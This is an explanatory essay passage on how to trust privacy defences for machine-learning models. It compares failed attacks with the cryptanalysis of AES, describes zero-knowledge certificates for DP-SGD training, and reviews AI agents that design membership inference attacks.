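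Developers sometimes rely on the gap between the privacy a proof guarantees and the privacy that attacks suggest. Nasr and colleagues describe researchers who train with guarantees so weak they are almost meaningless, in the hope that real privacy is much better, and cite an argument that language models trained with an epsilon of 100,000 might be safe in practice. This is reasonable if the gap comes from a loose proof, but if it comes from weak attacks, the people in the data are exposed to anyone who finds a better attack.

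A tight audit is more informative than a loose one because its lower bound nearly equals the proved epsilon. When the two are this close, no attack can do much better, no proof can give a much smaller epsilon, and the audit's adversary is strong enough to exploit the permitted leakage. If the lower bound is 1.6 and the proved epsilon is 8, the true value could be anywhere between them, or above 8 if the code is wrong.

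### Could a defence earn trust the way AES did?

Banks and governments rely on AES, a cipher, and SHA-3, an algorithm that condenses a file into a short fingerprint. Nobody has proved either secure, but people trust them because experts have attacked them for years without success. NIST picked AES in 2000 from 15 candidates and SHA-3 in 2012 from 64 submissions, after open competitions in which cryptographers attacked one another's designs. If failed attacks are enough reason to trust AES, they might also be enough reason to trust a privacy defence that has no proof.

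Jagielski and colleagues compare audits to cryptanalysis, the work of attacking ciphers, because both help people decide what to use. But they say experiments can't definitively measure an algorithm's privacy, since it is "hopeless to try to anticipate all future attacks".

There is a reasonable case for comparing privacy defences to ciphers. A defence could also have a simple, fixed design and a precise claim, and its designers could leave public challenges open for years. InstaHide and NeuraCrypt both came with challenges, which is partly why researchers found their weaknesses quickly. Cryptographers measure a cipher's safety margin by attacking versions with fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard requires. Auditors could do the same for DP-SGD by reducing the noise until their attacks succeed.

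DP-SGD with too little noise to give a meaningful privacy guarantee is probably the best candidate for this kind of trust. Its basic steps have not changed since 2016, the code is public, and many teams have attacked it. In the re-test by Aerni and colleagues, it leaked less than each of the five heuristic defences, but that advantage disappeared above about 91% accuracy.

The case against treating failed attacks as evidence of privacy is stronger for most other defences. A useful model has to reveal something about its data, so it is harder to say what would count as a flaw than it is for a cipher, whose output should look random to anyone without the key. The AES cipher is also the same algorithm wherever people use it, whereas how much a defended model leaks depends on the data, the network and the settings. Experience with photographs may not apply to hospital records. Designers also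 keep publishing new defences, so the small number of attackers have less time to test each one. For example, only three researchers carried out the re-test of five defences.

Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, said in Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* that the heuristic methods in machine learning security reminded him of cryptography in the 1950s and 1960s. He was discussing hidden backdoors in models, but the comparison also suits privacy defences.

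Researchers also have little reason to break their own work. In *Paper highlight*, a blog post about the re-test, Ted argues that the designers of the five defences probably did not intend to run meaningless tests. A stronger attack takes more effort to build and can only make the defence less convincing and the paper harder to publish. It is also difficult to attack something you have just built and believe in. Ted suggests that the same incentives may affect vendors who use attack scores to advertise their products as safe and GDPR-compliant. Ted gives no evidence about vendors, but they have more to lose from a bad result than academics do.

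Prizes can reward the wrong thing too, as Carlini complained when one went to InstaHide after the attack.

Ted thinks DP improves these incentives because the designer has to account for every privacy loss, and extra work on the proof can only make the result better. This is true of proofs but less so of code, because a developer has little reason to look for a noise error that improves accuracy. Ted runs a privacy technology consultancy, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

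Even in cryptography, trust based on failed attacks can change. *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, a post on a cryptography blog, discusses two results from Claude Mythos, an AI model Anthropic had not released. One is an attack on a signature scheme called HAWK, and the other improves on earlier attacks against a version of AES with fewer rounds than the standard.

### Evidence that does not depend on failed attacks

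A differential privacy proof already covers future attacks, so the remaining question is whether the program follows the proof. Developers can investigate that without attacking the model.

Cebere and colleagues test code directly by comparing the privacy loss they measure inside a program with the loss that its privacy accountant reports. A large difference in either direction suggests an error, even if the program has not violated its guarantee. These checks are much more sensitive than attacks, but a program that passes them may still have faults. Cebere and colleagues stopped examining each program once they had found a bug, so a corrected program could contain others.

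Cryptography offers a more direct check. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a company could prove that it trained its model correctly without showing anyone the data or the model. Shamsabadi and colleagues built the first system to do this for DP-SGD. The company and the auditor agree on the settings, then go through three stages.

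1. Commit to the data. The company gives the auditor a cryptographic commitment, which hides the data but prevents the company from changing it later.
2. Agree on the randomness. The company commits to a secret random number, the auditor replies with another, and the company combines them into a seed that determines the batches and the noise. The company cannot pick a seed that gives conveniently small noise, and the auditor never learns the seed.
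3. Train and prove. For every step, the company proves that it selected the batch, clipped each example's gradient, added the right noise and updated the weights as agreed.

The auditor then calculates epsilon from the settings using public privacy-accounting software. Shamsabadi and colleagues used the system to train a CIFAR-10 classifier with 91% accuracy and an epsilon of 0.55 in about 100 hours. Stopping after four hours gave 80% accuracy and an epsilon of 0.18. These are good results, but the researchers privately trained only a simple classifier on top of a network already trained on public images. Bellet, one of its designers, says the system is practical only up to about 10,000 weights, while VaultGemma has a billion.

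The certificate also does not check the accountant's mathematics or what the company did to the data before committing to it. The accountant assumes that batches are drawn at random, but the version that Shamsabadi and colleagues tested shuffles the data into batches. They say that switching to random draws would add very little overhead. If the company first mixed information from many people into each record, the guarantee would still protect each record but might no longer protect each person. Shamsabadi and colleagues suggest extending the system to rule this out.

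In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) examined nine systems that cryptographically certify properties of a model. They judged six, including Confidential-DPproof, at least partly vulnerable to a company that forges its training data. In their clearest example, which concerns accuracy, a model scored over 99% on the auditor's data and under 30% on new data of the same kind, although the company had trained it honestly on the forged records. They stress that the cryptography itself is not broken, but the certificates prove less than a reader might assume.

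Later systems need less computation. Bell and colleagues designed a private training method for simple models, such as logistic regression, in which verifying the privacy guarantee takes less work than training the model. The verifier checks that the company's solution is close to the best one, which is easier than finding the best one. On a problem the size of MNIST, verification took three hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for the earlier approach. The method does not cover neural networks.

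*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) proves each step of DP-SGD separately, which suits federated learning, where a dishonest participant might leave out the noise. Verification takes only 2 to 5 milliseconds, but producing the proof takes longer with more training examples.

Cryptographic certificates still depend on trust based on failed attacks. Confidential-DPproof generates its randomness with AES and fixes the seed with SHA-256, and nobody has proved either algorithm secure. It replaces trust in the company training the model with trust in algorithms that many more people have tried to break.

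### Audits built by AI

Designing a good attack has usually taken an expert weeks or months, so a failed attack often reflects how much time the tester had. AI systems are starting to change this. *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (Tran, Kotevska and Xiong, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that invent membership inference attacks, write and run the code, and use the results to decide what to try next. One agent looks for new ideas, while another improves the best ones so far.

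For each model and dataset, the system tried 100 designs, limiting each run to five minutes. Tran and colleagues then picked the design that did best, checked it by hand, and tested it on separate data. The table gives results for Pythia, an open language model with 1.4 billion weights, when the attacker sees only the text it generates. OpenEvolve is a general-purpose system in which an AI model improves programs by repeatedly changing their code.

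| Type of text | Measure | Best human-designed attack | OpenEvolve | AutoMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific preprints | AUC | 0.547 | 0.593 | 0.730 |
| | TPR at 1% FPR | 6.0% | 3.6% | 8.0% |
| Program code | AUC | 0.664 | 0.719 | 0.750 |
| | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.2% | 5.2% | 13.4% |
| Medical papers | AUC | 0.689 | 0.697 | 0.729 |
| | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.3% | 1.6% | 10.7% |

An auditor who tried only the human-designed attack on the preprints would have reported an AUC of 0.547, close to the 0.5 of random guessing, and might have concluded that the model had memorised almost nothing. The improvement at a low FPR was smaller there, from 6% to 8%. Tran and colleagues also found that what models memorise varies widely between datasets, so one attack may not be enough even for a single kind of model. A published attack can therefore fail on new data because its designers developed it on different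 data.

The attacks receive the text as well as the model's response, so an automated search for a high-scoring attack could find one that exploits differences between member and non-member texts unrelated to memorisation. Checking the winning attack by hand reduces this risk. The language models in the table had no privacy protection, so the experiment does not show that the system can defeat a defence. It also does not give a lower bound on epsilon, which would require canaries and a valid confidence interval.

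Another group's *AutoMIA* (2026), a separate system with the same name, also uses agents to find membership inference strategies, for language models and for models that handle both images and text. *DPrivBench* (2026) tests whether language models can judge from an algorithm's description whether it satisfies DP, before anyone writes the code. It presents this as a first check, similar to an expert's, and still recommends verified libraries for deployment.

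Automated search makes it easy to try many new attacks, so readers can reasonably ask more of a developer who reports that attacks failed. Running three attacks copied from earlier papers now takes very little effort. A search through a stated number of new designs, with the data and code available, would give readers some idea of how hard the developer tried. Adversaries can run the same search and repeat it later with better models, so a developer who relies on failed attacks has to keep attacking the model for as long as it remains available.
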